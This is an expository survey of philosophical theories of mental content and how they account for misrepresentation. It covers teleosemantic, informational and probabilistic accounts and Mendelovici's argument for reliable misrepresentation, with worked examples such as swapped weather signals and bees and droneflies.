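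The Stanford Encyclopedia also reports a more basic objection, that the theory may presuppose the content it is meant to explain. Many things might cause a given pattern of neural firing, and it is puzzling that shrews should be able to cause it only because mice can. The obvious explanation is that the person mistakes shrews for mice, but she can do that only if MOUSE already means mouse.

### Functions that a state can fail to perform

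A damaged heart still has the function of pumping blood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), most theories that explain content by function define a trait's function historically, as roughly what the trait did for an animal's ancestors that led natural selection to favour it. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but they did not spread because of it. Learning and other processes that resemble selection, possibly including the training of a machine, can also give a state a function.

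Dretske used this idea in a 1986 paper and in his book *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Indicating a condition, like carrying information, requires certainty and so cannot be false, but a state can have the function of indicating something and fail to do it. The leaking thermometer misrepresents the temperature because its maker gave it the function of indicating the temperature and the leak prevents it from doing so. Ryder gives an example from nature, a type of visual neuron that spread through a population because it responded to edges and so helped animals find their way around. If a bright flash makes it fire, it falsely represents an edge, because responding to flashes did not help it spread.

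Dretske tested the theory on a very simple organism, a kind of marine bacteria with tiny internal magnets, called magnetosomes, that pull them towards magnetic north. Oxygen is poisonous to these bacteria, and in the northern hemisphere the pull takes them down into sediment that contains little of it. A bar magnet held above them can lead them up to the surface, where they die. Dretske had been looking for "nature's way of making a mistake", and this seemed to be an example.

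The bacteria's magnetosomes misrepresent beside the bar magnet only if their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen. But they indicate this by indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, and selection favoured them for doing both. If their function is to indicate the field, they did so correctly beside the bar magnet, and the bacteria died because the field was unusual. A second detector would not solve the problem. If the bacteria could also find the sediment by its darkness, their state might still have the function of indicating "magnetic north or dim light", in which case the bar magnet would still cause no error.

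Dretske concluded that an organism can definitely misrepresent a distant condition only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it. There is then no fixed list of nearby signs that its internal state could have the function of indicating. A person can learn to recognise a cow by its smell, its bell or a neighbour's telephone call, but COW is not about any of these. However, this solution appears to rule out error in any innate sense that an animal can't retrain, which is hard to accept, and by 1988 Dretske no longer seemed to require learning for all content. Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, argues that Dretske's appeal to learning does not make misrepresentation possible. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, also concludes that the attempt to combine correlation with function fails, but he thinks the failure points towards a better theory.

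### What the user of a signal needs

Ruth Millikan shifted attention from the causes of a representation to its use. On her theory, a representation passes from a producer to a consumer, and selection or learning has adapted the two to work together. The content is the condition that must hold for the consumer to do its job the way earlier consumers did when doing it helped them survive and spread. She calls this the Normal way, with a capital letter because what is Normal in her sense may be rare.

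When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. The first beaver is the producer and the others are the consumers. Diving helped their ancestors only when there was danger near the splash, so a splash means there is danger at that place and time. If there isn't any, the splash is false and the beavers have wasted some energy.

Suppose that nine splashes in ten are false alarms. The probability of danger, given a splash, would be only 0.1, far below the certainty that Dretske required. But a beaver loses little by diving, and one true alarm may save its life, so selection can still favour diving at every splash. Millikan's theory therefore allows errors to outnumber true signals. It doesn't allow the signal to have always been false, because the signal gets its content from past successes.

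Millikan's theory also explains how the bacteria can be wrong. According to Delancey's *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, magnetosomes help the bacterium by moving it away from oxygen. Pointing north was never useful in itself. The magnetosome therefore represents the direction of safety, and it is wrong beside the bar magnet. Similarly, a frog's visual system sends a signal that makes its tongue shoot out at small, dark, moving things. Only food benefited the frog's ancestors, so the signal means that there is frog food at that place and time, and it is false of a passing pellet.

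Critics object that the frog needs food that is free of infection and has no crow waiting beside it. If the content of the frog's signal includes every condition that had to hold for the frog to benefit, it becomes absurdly specific. Millikan replies that the frog's visual system couldn't have had the function of signalling such things, because nothing that reaches the frog's eye carries information about them. This reply gives the producer of the signal a larger part in fixing its content than some of her earlier statements suggest, and it is not obvious how to reconcile them.

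Paul Pietroski raised a different objection using an invented species, the kimu. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state, B, that responds to red. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb a hill to see something red, such as the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, which is the only reason the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, B means that there are no snorf here, although a kimu might not recognise a snorf if it met one.

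Pietroski thinks that B obviously means red. If someone plants a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu will rush to join the snorf. For Pietroski, they see the flag correctly and know nothing about snorf, while for Millikan they misrepresent the place as safe. If a fault in a kimu's eye produces B on a safe green hill, the kimu is wrong according to Pietroski and right according to Millikan. Millikan accepts this consequence. She argues that a representation need not represent what causes it, since a tortoise can think that there is food ahead even though it can't see that something is nutritious. Her argument works better for the tortoise, which at least eats what it finds, than for the kimu, which doesn't behave as if it were concerned with snorf even when it sees one.

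### What the senses respond to

Karen Neander's theory implies that B represents red, as Pietroski thinks it should. She holds that a sensory system has the function of responding to certain things by going into certain states, and that each state represents the cause to which the system is supposed to respond with that state. Selection can favour only a sensitivity that ancestors had, and the kimu's ancestors were sensitive to red, not to the absence of snorf.

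She adds a condition about means and ends to prevent B from representing the light on the retina instead. Let C be a distant cause and P a nearer one on the same chain. The state represents C and not P if selection favoured the response to P because it was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round. The eye, for example, responds to reflected light in order to respond to red things, and not the reverse.

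Neander's main example is a hungry toad, which will snap at a strip of cardboard that moves lengthwise like a worm. On Millikan's theory, the toad has mistaken cardboard for food. On Neander's, its visual state correctly represents something of roughly the right size, shape and motion, because its visual system was never sensitive to nutritional value.

Some philosophers worry that this leaves too little room for error. Neander can reply that errors remain possible when the system responds to the wrong visible features. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions that frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs. People with undamaged brains also make such errors when a contrast illusion makes something that isn't red look red. Neander also argues that the contents she proposes suit the science of vision better, since scientists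 generally explain how an animal recognises food by first explaining how it detects shape and movement.

A harder problem is that some perceptual contents don't seem to cause the states that represent them. Todd Ganson argues that people see how far away things are partly by using cues that correlate with distance but aren't caused by it. Neander's theory also covers only sensory representations. Tomorrow can't cause a thought about tomorrow, so she needs a further account of such thoughts. Her means-and-ends condition is also still disputed. Peter Schulte has proposed a modified version, and PhilArchive lists a forthcoming paper by Lance Balthazar that challenges the condition with cases from colour vision.

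Dretske, Millikan and Neander all rely on history, which creates an odd exception. Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact duplicate of a living person. Swampman, as philosophers call him, walks and talks like the original, but he has no ancestors and has learned nothing. On a strictly historical theory, his states have no content, so if he sees a horse at night and says "cow", he isn't wrong about anything. Some defenders accept this, while others look for a kind of function that doesn't depend on the past.

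### Favoured conditions

None of these theories has won general agreement, but all of them treat an error as a departure from favoured conditions, in which the state has the right cause or corresponds to the right thing. These conditions may be a series of lessons, a well-lit field or the past occasions on which a signal helped an animal. Fodor instead appeals to a causal connection on which all the others depend. In each case, the true uses determine the content, and a false use is false because it differs from them. This explanation works for occasional errors like the one about the horse on a dark night, but Mendelovici argues that it doesn't work for errors that are stable and useful.

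| Theory | Content-fixing conditions | Errors it permits | When it makes error impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content as strict information | All occasions on which the state can occur | None | Always |
| Dretske's learning period | The lessons in which someone acquires the concept | Later responses to other things | During the lessons and, if Fodor is right, whenever the same cause would have worked then |
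| Ideal conditions (Stampe, Tye) | Good viewing conditions and a perceiver in good order | Mistakes due to darkness, distance, drugs or injury | Whenever conditions are ideal |
| Fodor's asymmetric dependence | The causal law on which the state's other causes depend | Responses to anything whose effect depends on that law | When the causes depend equally on one another, or when no law meets the conditions |
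| Dretske's functions of indication | The circumstances in which selection or learning favoured the state for what it indicated | Failures to indicate, as with the leaking thermometer | When the function could equally be to indicate a nearer cause, as with the bacteria |
| Millikan's consumer theory | Past occasions on which the consumer succeeded in the Normal way | Any use without the condition that success required, even if most uses are like this | On the past successes themselves, or if there were none |
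| Neander's informational theory | The causes to which selection favoured a response | Responses to other causes, through illusion or damage | Whenever the system responds to the right features, even if the toad is snapping at cardboard |

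## Can statistical measures of information detect a systematic error?

A theory of content would not need to appeal to favoured conditions if errors showed up in the statistics themselves. Neuroscientists routinely measure how much information a nerve cell carries about a stimulus. *How Neurons Mean* (Eliasmith, 2000) puts the figure at about three bits per electrical pulse. A theory that based content on such measurements would be precise and testable, and it might separate true signals from false ones without appealing to learning, good viewing conditions or evolutionary history.

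The usual measure is mutual information, which comes from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication (1948). Let W be some feature of the world, such as the weather, and let S be a signal. Then

I(W; S) = Σ P(w, s) log₂ [P(w, s) / (P(w) P(s))]

where the sum runs over every combination of a state w and a signal s. The result is the average number of bits by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero if the signal has nothing to do with the weather, and one bit if the signal always settles which of two equally likely states the weather is in.

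### Two weather signals

Suppose cold, mild and hot days are equally likely in a town, and two systems, A and B, each send a signal every morning. B works just as A does, except that someone has swapped its labels.

| Weather | A's usual signal | B's usual signal |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | "cold" | "mild" |
| Mild | "mild" | "hot" |
| Hot | "hot" | "cold" |

For each kind of weather, each system gives its usual signal 90% of the time and each of the other two signals 5% of the time. If the words have their ordinary meanings, A is right on 90% of days and B on 5%.

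Before any signal, a listener's uncertainty about the weather is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. After a signal from either system, one kind of weather has a probability of 0.9 and the other two have 0.05 each, which leaves about 0.569 bits of uncertainty. A signal from either system therefore carries about 1.02 bits of information about the weather.

Relabelling the signals one-to-one can't change the total. If each old signal s becomes a new signal f(s), then P(w, f(s)) equals P(w, s) and P(f(s)) equals P(s), so every term in the sum keeps its value. The same is true of the thermometer with the slipped plate, whose offset only relabels its marks. A probe, which is a simple model trained to read a variable from a neural network's internal activity, could likewise recover the weather equally well from A and B.

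A count of correct signals does distinguish the two systems, at 90% for one and 5% for the other, but we can make that count only after deciding that "cold" means cold.

Uneven frequencies could help reveal the swap only to people who already had a view about what the labels meant. A codebreaker can often undo a simple substitution cipher by guessing that the most common letter in the coded message stands for E, but that guess relies on knowing English. Similarly, if hot days were rare, B would rarely send "cold", and the townspeople might find that suspicious, but only because they already took "cold" to mean cold. If they knew nothing about the labels, they would conclude that "cold" was the signal for something rare.

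### Dropping the demand for certainty

Mutual information is an average over all signals, so it is unlikely to give the content of any particular one. Several theorists have therefore used the probabilities from which it is calculated. They reject Dretske's requirement that a signal make its content certain, and they compare probabilities with one another so that they don't have to choose a threshold below certainty.

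On Eliasmith's theory, a state refers to the set of causes on which it statistically depends most across all stimulus conditions. A cat in bad light may set off DOG, the state that usually occurs when someone sees a dog. Although the state depends most on the cat on that occasion, it depends most on dogs across all conditions, so it misrepresents the cat as a dog.

Marius Usher proposed a similar theory in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001). As Sebastián and Artiga, in *Information and Metacognition*, set it out, a state R represents S if and only if

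P(R | S) > P(R | S*) for every other candidate S*, and

P(S | R) > P(S | R*) for every other representation R*.

Roughly, S must be the thing most likely to produce R, and R must be the best sign of S that the system has.

An alarm shows how much error this permits. Suppose that a predator is nearby on 1% of occasions, that a bird gives an alarm call on 95% of those, and that it also calls on 10% of the occasions when there is no predator. In 10,000 occasions, we would expect these numbers:

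| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No predator | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,085 | 8,915 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,085 alarms coincide with a predator, yet the alarm satisfies both of Usher's conditions. An alarm is more likely when a predator is present than when none is (95% against 10%), and a predator is more likely after an alarm than after silence (about 9% against 0.06%). The alarm therefore represents a predator, even though it is false about ten times out of eleven. Millikan reached a similar result for the beaver's splash by considering what had benefited beavers, whereas Usher's conditions use only probabilities.

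These theories have more trouble with a signal that is always false than with one that is usually false. The alarm can mean predator because it raises the probability of a predator almost ninefold, from 1% to nearly 9%. If no alarm had ever coincided with a predator, an alarm would lower that probability to zero, and on these theories it would be a sign of safety. Things that don't exist, such as caloric, are harder still to accommodate, because no signal can change their probability from zero.

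So the direction in which a signal moves a probability matters, rather than how often the signal is true. B's "cold" is true on 5% of the days when it occurs, not much worse than the alarm's 9%. But it reduces the probability of cold weather from 33% to 5% and raises that of hot weather to 90%. On Usher's theory, B's "cold" therefore means hot, and B is right as often as A.

### Errors by other people's standards

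Eliasmith has another way to count B as wrong. He recognises social and absolute misrepresentation as well as personal misrepresentation, which is a failure to do as well as one could have done. Imagine someone who can't tell cats from dogs and calls them all dogs. Her state depends most strongly on cats and dogs together, so she makes no personal error when she calls a cat a dog. But she misrepresents the cat socially, because the corresponding state in the observers around her depends on dogs alone. If nobody could tell the difference, the error would be absolute, and possible observers who could tell would set the standard.

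This idea is attractive because it allows a person, or even a whole community, to be wrong in the same way every time. The difficulty is in deciding which states are "corresponding". Suppose one woman's brain works like B in a town where everyone else's works like A. To show that she is wrong, we have to pair one of her states with one of her neighbours' and find that the two depend on different weather. If we pair the states by what they depend on, we will never find a mismatch. We could instead pair them by the words people utter, by their location in the brain or by what they make people do. Any of these might reveal an error, but each uses facts beyond the statistical relation between the state and the weather.

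### Content as a change in probability

Brian Skyrms, in his book *Signals* (2010), didn't look for the one thing that a signal represents. He identified its content with everything it does to the probabilities. Isaac (2018), in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, defends the same view and traces the mathematics to Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma code. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the possible states of the world, the content of a signal s is the list, or vector,

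⟨log P(w₁ | s)/P(w₁), log P(w₂ | s)/P(w₂), …⟩.

An entry is positive if the signal makes that state more likely, negative if it makes the state less likely, and zero if it makes no difference. With logarithms to base 2, the alarm's vector has entries of about +3.13 for a predator and −0.12 for no predator. The vector for A's "cold" has +1.43 for cold weather and −2.74 for each of the other states.

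Unlike mutual information, the vector distinguishes A's "cold" from B's. But B's "cold" has its +1.43 under hot weather, and read that way it is perfectly accurate. Isaac accepts that content of this kind is, in a sense, always true. For example, damp, smouldering grass can produce smoke without any fire, but the smoke still means that fire has become more likely. This is true because smoke and fire so often go together, and the absence of a fire on one occasion doesn't contradict it.

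Isaac also cites a practical success. For each word in a large collection of texts, Bullinaria and Levy calculated the factor by which its presence changes the probability of finding each other word nearby. They then used the results to answer synonym questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language. Of the representations they tried, vectors of the logarithms of these factors, with negative values replaced by zeros, did best.

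This is good evidence that the vectors capture something about meaning, but the evidence concerns relations between words. If someone replaced every word in the texts and the test with its own nonsense string, the method would score just as well. Isaac himself says the vectors give the information words carry about one another, which isn't the same as their meaning.

Fireflies are a harder case because their signals can deceive. Females of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Isaac reports that Skyrms treats such a flash as a kind of half-truth. It raises the probability that a *Photinus* female is nearby, but also the probability that a predator is.

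The male that flies to his death has clearly made some kind of mistake. It is less clear that the flash has false content, since both of the probabilities it conveys really have gone up. Suppose the deceivers multiplied until they produced nearly every flash. A male that followed a flash would then nearly always meet a predator, but the vector would still be accurate, because it would be based on the new probabilities. Calling the flash a half-truth describes the deception well, but it doesn't make the content false, even when nearly every flash is deceptive.

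### When the probabilities change

Isaac thinks real error might arise in another way. Shannon's theory assumes that the source of the signals is ergodic, which means, roughly, that its probabilities are stable and long-run frequencies match them. The world may not meet this assumption. If one set of probabilities fixes a signal's content and those probabilities later shift, the signal could convey a change in probability that no longer occurs. Isaac presents this as a conjecture and leaves the full analysis for later work.

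We can test the idea with the weather signals. Suppose A works properly for 1,000 days, and then a repairer crosses its wires so that it behaves like B. The next morning, "cold" probably accompanies a hot day. If the signal's content still comes from the first 1,000 days, it is badly wrong, and the error follows a regular rule.

How long the error lasts depends on which days fix the content. If every day so far counts equally, then after n days before the fault and m days after it,

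P(cold | "cold") = (0.9n + 0.05m)/(n + m)

P(hot | "cold") = (0.05n + 0.9m)/(n + m).

The two are equal when m = n. From the 2,001st day onwards, "cold" therefore favours hot weather, and B's signals are mostly right again. If only the latest 100 days count, this happens after 50 days. In both cases the error lasts only while the content lags behind the change in the wiring. Swapping the wires again every few weeks might keep the content permanently out of date, but the pattern of error would keep changing too, unlike the slipped plate's constant error of five degrees.

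The error lasts indefinitely only if the first 1,000 days fix the content permanently, in which case something must single out those days. Dretske's learning period or a history of selection would do this, but both reintroduce the favoured conditions that a purely statistical theory was supposed to avoid. Isaac's proposal also fails to detect the error in a system whose labels have been swapped from the start, because the system's probabilities have never changed and so its content has never been out of date.

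### Bees and droneflies

Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, grant that these theories allow some errors but argue that they rule out other, more frequent ones. The dronefly is a harmless insect that looks and flies like a honeybee, so predators leave it alone. Let R be the state that makes a predator avoid bees. Suppose that bees and droneflies each produce R 60% of the time, and that 40% of these insects are bees and 60% are droneflies. Then, when R occurs, the insect is a bee 40% of the time and a dronefly 60% of the time.

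Artiga and Sebastián call this systematic misrepresentation, by which they mean only that R is false more often than it is true. Usher's theory does not give this result. Since bees are no more likely than droneflies to produce R, R fails his first condition and does not represent bees. When imitators are common, predators also have less reason to avoid things with a bee's usual appearance, and real bees might evolve to look different. Droneflies would then produce R more often than bees do, and on Usher's theory R could even mean dronefly.

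Robert Rupert, who holds a similar theory for representations of natural kinds, seems willing to accept such results. He discusses females that use an internal state to choose a mate, and suggests that if the state corresponds better to males of another species, it may well represent those males. Artiga and Sebastián reply that this makes the animals' behaviour mysterious, since it is hard to see why a predator would refuse harmless food if R means dronefly.

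They also object that on Usher's theory content depends on how common things are, as if one could change what a frog's state means "by simply killing some bees". This seems overstated, because killing bees doesn't alter how likely a surviving bee is to produce R, and Usher's first condition compares only likelihoods of that kind. If bees produced R 61% of the time and droneflies 60%, R could represent bees however rare they were, and most of its uses could be false. The real weakness is that a small change in these likelihoods can change what R means. If the bees' figure falls from 61% to 59%, R stops meaning bee, although the predator behaves as before and for the same reason.

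Rupert's theory includes a clause that might soften this. If two kinds of thing produce a state about equally often, and much more often than anything else does, the state represents both. But then R means "bee or dronefly" and is never wrong about either, even though this is the case in which the predator confuses the two insects most thoroughly.

Comparing representations with one another causes a different problem. A person may see and hear the same ball roll behind a screen. Unless the visual and auditory states are equally good signs of its path, only the better one satisfies Usher's second condition, so the other doesn't represent the path at all. Brains often represent the same thing in more than one way, and one would expect a theory of content to allow this.

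Artiga and Sebastián conclude that theories of content need to supplement information with something like biological function, or replace information with it. Ryder uses functions to explain misrepresentation in his model of how the cortex learns to detect correlated properties. In *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, Usher argues that statistical relations can explain misrepresentation without functions.

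### Near causes and disjunctions

The statistics also tend to favour causes that are too close to the brain. Suppose a cow produces a certain pattern on the retina 95% of the time, the pattern produces COW 95% of the time, and COW never occurs without the pattern. A cow then produces COW only about 90% of the time, because either step can fail. The pattern is the more likely cause, so on Usher's theory COW represents the pattern.

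Eliasmith discusses a version of this problem in which DOG might represent photons instead of dogs. He says DOG can't represent any particular photon, because a photon ceases to exist at the retina while the neurons go on firing. One could instead propose that DOG represents the set of all photons that have ever bounced off a dog and were about to reach an eye. He answers that the dog is a simpler candidate, that people also hear, smell and touch dogs, and that they use DOG to draw conclusions that make sense only for dogs, such as that the thing is vicious.

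The last answer is the most convincing, but it relies on what happens after the state occurs. In a later statement of the theory, Eliasmith again makes content depend partly on how the brain then transforms the state. This may well improve the theory, but it is then no longer purely statistical.

Sebastián and Artiga raise the problem for states inside the brain. The visual system processes colour and motion separately before combining them into a representation of, say, a moving red ball. They argue that this final state depends at least as strongly on the earlier motion state as on the ball, so on Usher's theory it would represent the motion state. The argument works if we take the colour and motion states together, but the motion state alone seems a poor choice, since a moving green ball would also produce it. If a theory implies that visual states represent earlier visual states in this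 way, it cannot distinguish seeing a red ball move from thinking about one's own visual states.

Roche and Sober asked whether any purely probabilistic theory could solve both the disjunction problem and the distality problem. They examined eight simple theories, two of which are equivalent, and 240 combinations of them. Their tests are lenient, since a theory passes if it gives the right answer on just one assignment of probabilities that fits the problem. Some theories pass the first test and some pass the second, but none of these passes both.

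The two directions of probability explain much of this result. If we choose the content that is most probable given the state, "a cow or a horse in the dark" must be more probable than "a cow" whenever both animals sometimes produce COW, as in the earlier example. Distance is less of a problem in this direction. Roche and Sober construct a case in which the intended cause has a probability of about 0.68, compared with about 0.63 for a nearer cause and 0.64 for a more distant one.

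An alternative is to choose the content that makes the state most probable. If cows produce COW 90% of the time and horses in the dark 50%, then "a cow or a horse in the dark" produces it at a rate in between, so this rule selects cow over the disjunction. But it also selects the retinal pattern over cow, because the pattern makes COW more probable. Roche and Sober prove that this happens whenever a distant cause acts only through a nearer one and does not always produce it. They also tried the correlation coefficient and a two-step theory based on mutual information, and both fail to select the distant cause.

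Weissglass (2020), in *Greatest surprise reduction semantics*, offers another information-theoretic solution to the problems of misrepresentation and disjunction. If "surprise reduction" means how much a cause raises the probability of the state, the proof about nearer causes also applies to this solution.

Roche and Sober don't claim to have ruled out every possible theory. They found one that passes both tests, which chooses the content X with the largest value of

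P(X | B)² − P(X)²

where B is the occurrence of the belief. They can't see why anyone should square the probabilities, and the theory fails a stricter version of the disjunction test in which each of the two causes makes the belief more likely, as cows and horses do with COW. Still, they regard the approach as a research programme that has met some obstacles and may yet overcome them.

The swapped labels are a more general obstacle to detecting systematic error than anything in these proofs. Roche and Sober define a purely probabilistic theory as one that uses only a set of possible causes and the probabilities that connect them with a state. B's "cold" is connected with hot weather by the same probabilities as A's "hot". Any such theory that assigns hot weather to A's "hot" must therefore also assign it to B's "cold", whatever formula it uses. On such a theory, B's signals are true on 90%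 of days. To count them as mostly false, a theorist needs some further fact about "cold", such as that people put on their coats when they receive it.

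## Can an information-based theory allow errors that are stable and useful?

A purely probabilistic theory leaves out some facts, including what people do with a signal. Theories that appeal to learning, good conditions or natural selection can use such facts to explain why a horse mistaken for a cow on a dark night doesn't count towards the content of COW. Mendelovici argued in 2013 that these theories still rule out an important kind of error, in which a representation is false every time but still useful to whoever has it. She developed the argument in 2016 in reply to a critic.

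She uses the analogy of the SAT, which could be reliable without being valid. Similarly, a reliable misrepresentation covaries with one property but represents another. Suppose that nothing is coloured. RED, the state that occurs when someone sees a thing as red, would still covary with how surfaces reflect light.

Writers on animal signals use "reliable" in another sense. *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution* follows Godfrey-Smith in assessing a mechanism's reliability by how often it gives a false alarm and how often it misses something real. A state that is always false is unreliable by that standard, but it is reliable in Mendelovici's sense if the same circumstances produce it each time.

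### False on every use

Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, gives a definition with three clauses. A representation R of a property P reliably misrepresents for an organism if and only if:

1. R represents P.
2. Whenever the organism uses R to attribute P to something, the attribution is false.
3. These attributions regularly occur in the presence of some type of situation.

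Mendelovici's earlier definition required only that "most or all" of the things in question lack the property. In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, Artiga (2013) pointed out that this wording covers ordinary false alarms. A cockroach has fine hairs at the rear of its abdomen that respond to moving air. When the air moves fast enough, certain neurons fire and the cockroach runs. Selection favoured this response because a predator sometimes caused the draught, so on Millikan's theory the firing means that a predator is near. The signal is probably false most of the time, but Millikan's theory can easily allow that, as it does for the beaver's splash. Mendelovici therefore changed "most or all" to "all". She doubts that false alarms met even the old definition, since many different things can set them off.

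Under the stricter wording, every mark on the slipped plate still qualifies, because none of them is ever correct. But the bubble thermometer, strictly speaking, no longer qualifies, because its 12 mark is correct whenever the cellar is at 12 °C.

The definition also implies that the same state could reliably misrepresent for one creature but not for another that lived on a planet where things really were coloured. And someone whose colour experiences were all false could still have true thoughts about colour. They could think that red is more like orange than like blue, or that a certain banana isn't red, because neither thought attributes redness to anything.

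### How a false representation earns its keep

A representation that is never true can be useful because many tasks require only that it occur in the same circumstances each time. If a driver's car always looks red to her, she can find it in a car park by looking for something red, whether or not the paint has the property she sees it as having. Mendelovici calls this re-identification. Such representations also help people tell things apart. Suppose that sweetness and bitterness, as people experience them, are not properties of food. Food with plenty of sugar will still taste sweet and many toxic compounds will still taste bitter, so a child will swallow the sugary food and spit out the bitter compounds.

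The weather signals with the swapped labels work the same way. A newcomer who knew nothing about the words could learn by trial and error which signal called for a coat, and would do as well with system B as with system A. For tasks like this, it is enough that different things produce different states and that the same thing keeps producing the same state.

Because mere reliability is useful, Mendelovici expects most reliable misrepresentations to help their owners, remain stable across generations and have a robust cause. She calls cases with these features clean cases, and colour experience would be one if nothing were coloured. She does not offer these features as a complete definition, but she argues that the vagueness doesn't matter, because a theory that wrongly rules out even some cases has a problem wherever the boundary of the category lies.

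### Three theories and a clean case

Mendelovici first argues that information-based theories cannot allow clean cases. On one version of the ideal-conditions theory, conditions are ideal when a state helps its owner to survive or flourish. A state represents whatever it corresponds to in those conditions, so it cannot be false in them. When RED helps the driver find her car, it corresponds to the way the paint reflects light, so it represents that property truly. To say that RED represents a colour that nothing has, a defender of the theory would have to claim that seeing colours never helps anyone.

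On a theory based on natural selection, what a state represents depends on what helped the animal's ancestors, whose circumstances may have been different. In a clean case they weren't, so if RED usefully covaries with reflectance now, it presumably did in earlier generations too. Selection then favoured RED because it matched reflectance, so RED represents reflectance. Dretske's 1988 theory, which allows learning to supply the function, gives the same result. On that theory, RED could acquire the function of indicating redness only if something red had at some time caused it and the resulting behaviour had been rewarded.

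The theorist can allow for reliable misrepresentation by supposing that the environment changed. For example, the world might once have been coloured, and RED might have come to covary with reflectance alone after the colours vanished.

| Generation | What RED covaries with | What RED represents | Are its attributions true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the colours vanish | Colour | Colour | Yes |
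| Soon afterwards | Reflectance | Colour | Never |
| Much later | Reflectance | Reflectance | Yes |

The people in the middle row make the same mistake every time. But the mistake doesn't last, because RED stays useful, and eventually its match with reflectance explains why they and their descendants have it. The content then changes and the error disappears, as it did for the lizards whose sensor had shifted. Mendelovici concludes that the theory allows reliable misrepresentation only while content lags behind a change in the world. If people have always seen colours under much the same conditions, there is no such lag.

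A reviewer of her 2016 paper suggested that a representation might remain false while the system that uses it succeeds by accident. Millikan gives an example of accidental success. A chameleon's skin normally protects it by changing to match its surroundings. One day the skin fails to match, and the chameleon is so conspicuous that a passer-by takes pity on it and moves it to a leaf of the right colour. The chameleon is now safe, but not in the way its ancestors were.

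This would become a reliable misrepresentation only if the accident kept happening in the same conditions. Mendelovici replies that if sympathetic people were always nearby, a pitiable colour would help chameleons survive, and selection would start to preserve the mechanism because it produced that colour. After enough generations, the accident would become the mechanism's normal way of working. In the same way, a representation that repeatedly succeeded by accident would acquire a new content, and its uses would then be true.

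Her example of bees is more useful to a theorist. Suppose that, by a fluke, there is never nectar in one direction from any hive, but something in the environment regularly makes bees dance for that direction. Every such dance is false. On Millikan's theory it still means that there is nectar in that direction, because a general rule connects dances with directions and the bees' other dances have made that rule useful. Mendelovici counts this as an unclean case because it depends on a fluke, but it shows that a state can be false on every use if it belongs to a system whose other members are often true. This doesn't help with colour, where every member of the system would be false, or with the slipped plate, where the rule connecting marks with temperatures has itself moved by five degrees.

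Fodor's theory has no lag between fixing a content and having it. For RED to represent redness on his theory, both of these must be true:

(a) If redness didn't cause RED, reflectance wouldn't cause it either.

(b) If reflectance didn't cause RED, redness still would.

Philosophers usually test such conditionals by considering the possible situation that is most like the actual one and in which the "if" clause is true. If nothing is red, redness does not actually cause RED, so the situation to consider for (a) is the actual one. Reflectance does cause RED in that situation, so (a) is false and RED does not represent redness.

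Fodor could reply that there can be laws about things that don't exist. Perhaps it is a law that unicorn horn makes poisoned water safe to drink, even though there are no unicorns. Similarly, it might be a law that redness causes RED, and reflectance's effect on RED might depend on that law. Mendelovici objects that this is needlessly complicated. The connection between reflectance and RED is at least as strong as the one between horses and thoughts of horses, yet the reply makes it depend on a still stronger connection that has never operated. She also sees no reason to expect that brain states that evolved to respond to reflectance would respond to real colours if there were any. In 1990 Fodor considered requiring that the represented property must actually have caused some uses of the state, which would rule out this case.

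Her emphasis on strength is slightly misleading, because Fodor compares connections by which one depends on the other, and other connections could in principle depend on a weak one. Her complaint about complexity still seems sound. Scientists explain how reflected light produces RED by describing receptors in the eye and signals to the brain, without mentioning any further redness. With mice and shrews, by contrast, the mousey look at least gave some reason to think that one connection depended on the other.

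### Tying truth to another kind of success

Mendelovici traces all these results to a common feature of the theories. Each defines a state's content in terms of conditions in which the state succeeds in some way other than by being true, such as by helping its owner or having a strong causal connection with something. She calls this nonsemantic success. If a state's content is whatever it corresponds to when it succeeds in this way, it can't be false under conditions of that type, so every false use must also have some other fault. For the horse on the dark night, that fault is the poor light, but in a clean case there is no other fault.

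Many defenders of these theories would call the same feature an advantage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, teleological theories derive the norms of mental content from norms of function, which they take to be purely descriptive. *Can a Theory of Content Rely on Selected Effect Functions?*, which defends explaining content by natural selection, also relies on the connection between correct representation and successful behaviour. If a bee's dance means that there is nectar 250 metres away in the direction of the sun, the dance's correctness can help explain why the other bees find nectar there.

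It is reasonable to want this from a theory of content, and it creates a problem for Mendelovici. When the driver finds her car, the reflectance of the paint explains her success. A redness that the paint doesn't have adds nothing to the explanation. To justify saying that RED represents redness, Mendelovici needs a case in which the false content explains something that the covariation doesn't.

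### Heaviness on the moon

Her main example is the feeling of heaviness. When someone picks up a dictionary, the feeling covaries with a relation between the book and the Earth, but the heaviness seems to belong to the book itself, as its shape does. A two-kilogram dictionary weighs about 20 newtons on Earth and would weigh about 3 on the moon, although the book itself would be unchanged.

People use the feeling of heaviness successfully to find the dictionary in a dark room or to tell materials apart by lifting them. But someone might also wrongly infer from it that the dictionary would be hard to lift on the moon. Mendelovici suggests that the feeling is a reliable misrepresentation, which would explain both the successes and the mistake. On her account, the feeling helps people find and sort things because it is reliable, but it leads to a false conclusion about the moon because it attributes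 to the book an intrinsic heaviness that the book doesn't have. The inference itself is reasonable, since an intrinsic heaviness would go wherever the book went. She does not claim that this account of heaviness is correct, but argues that psychologists should decide whether it is and that a theory of content shouldn't settle the matter in advance.

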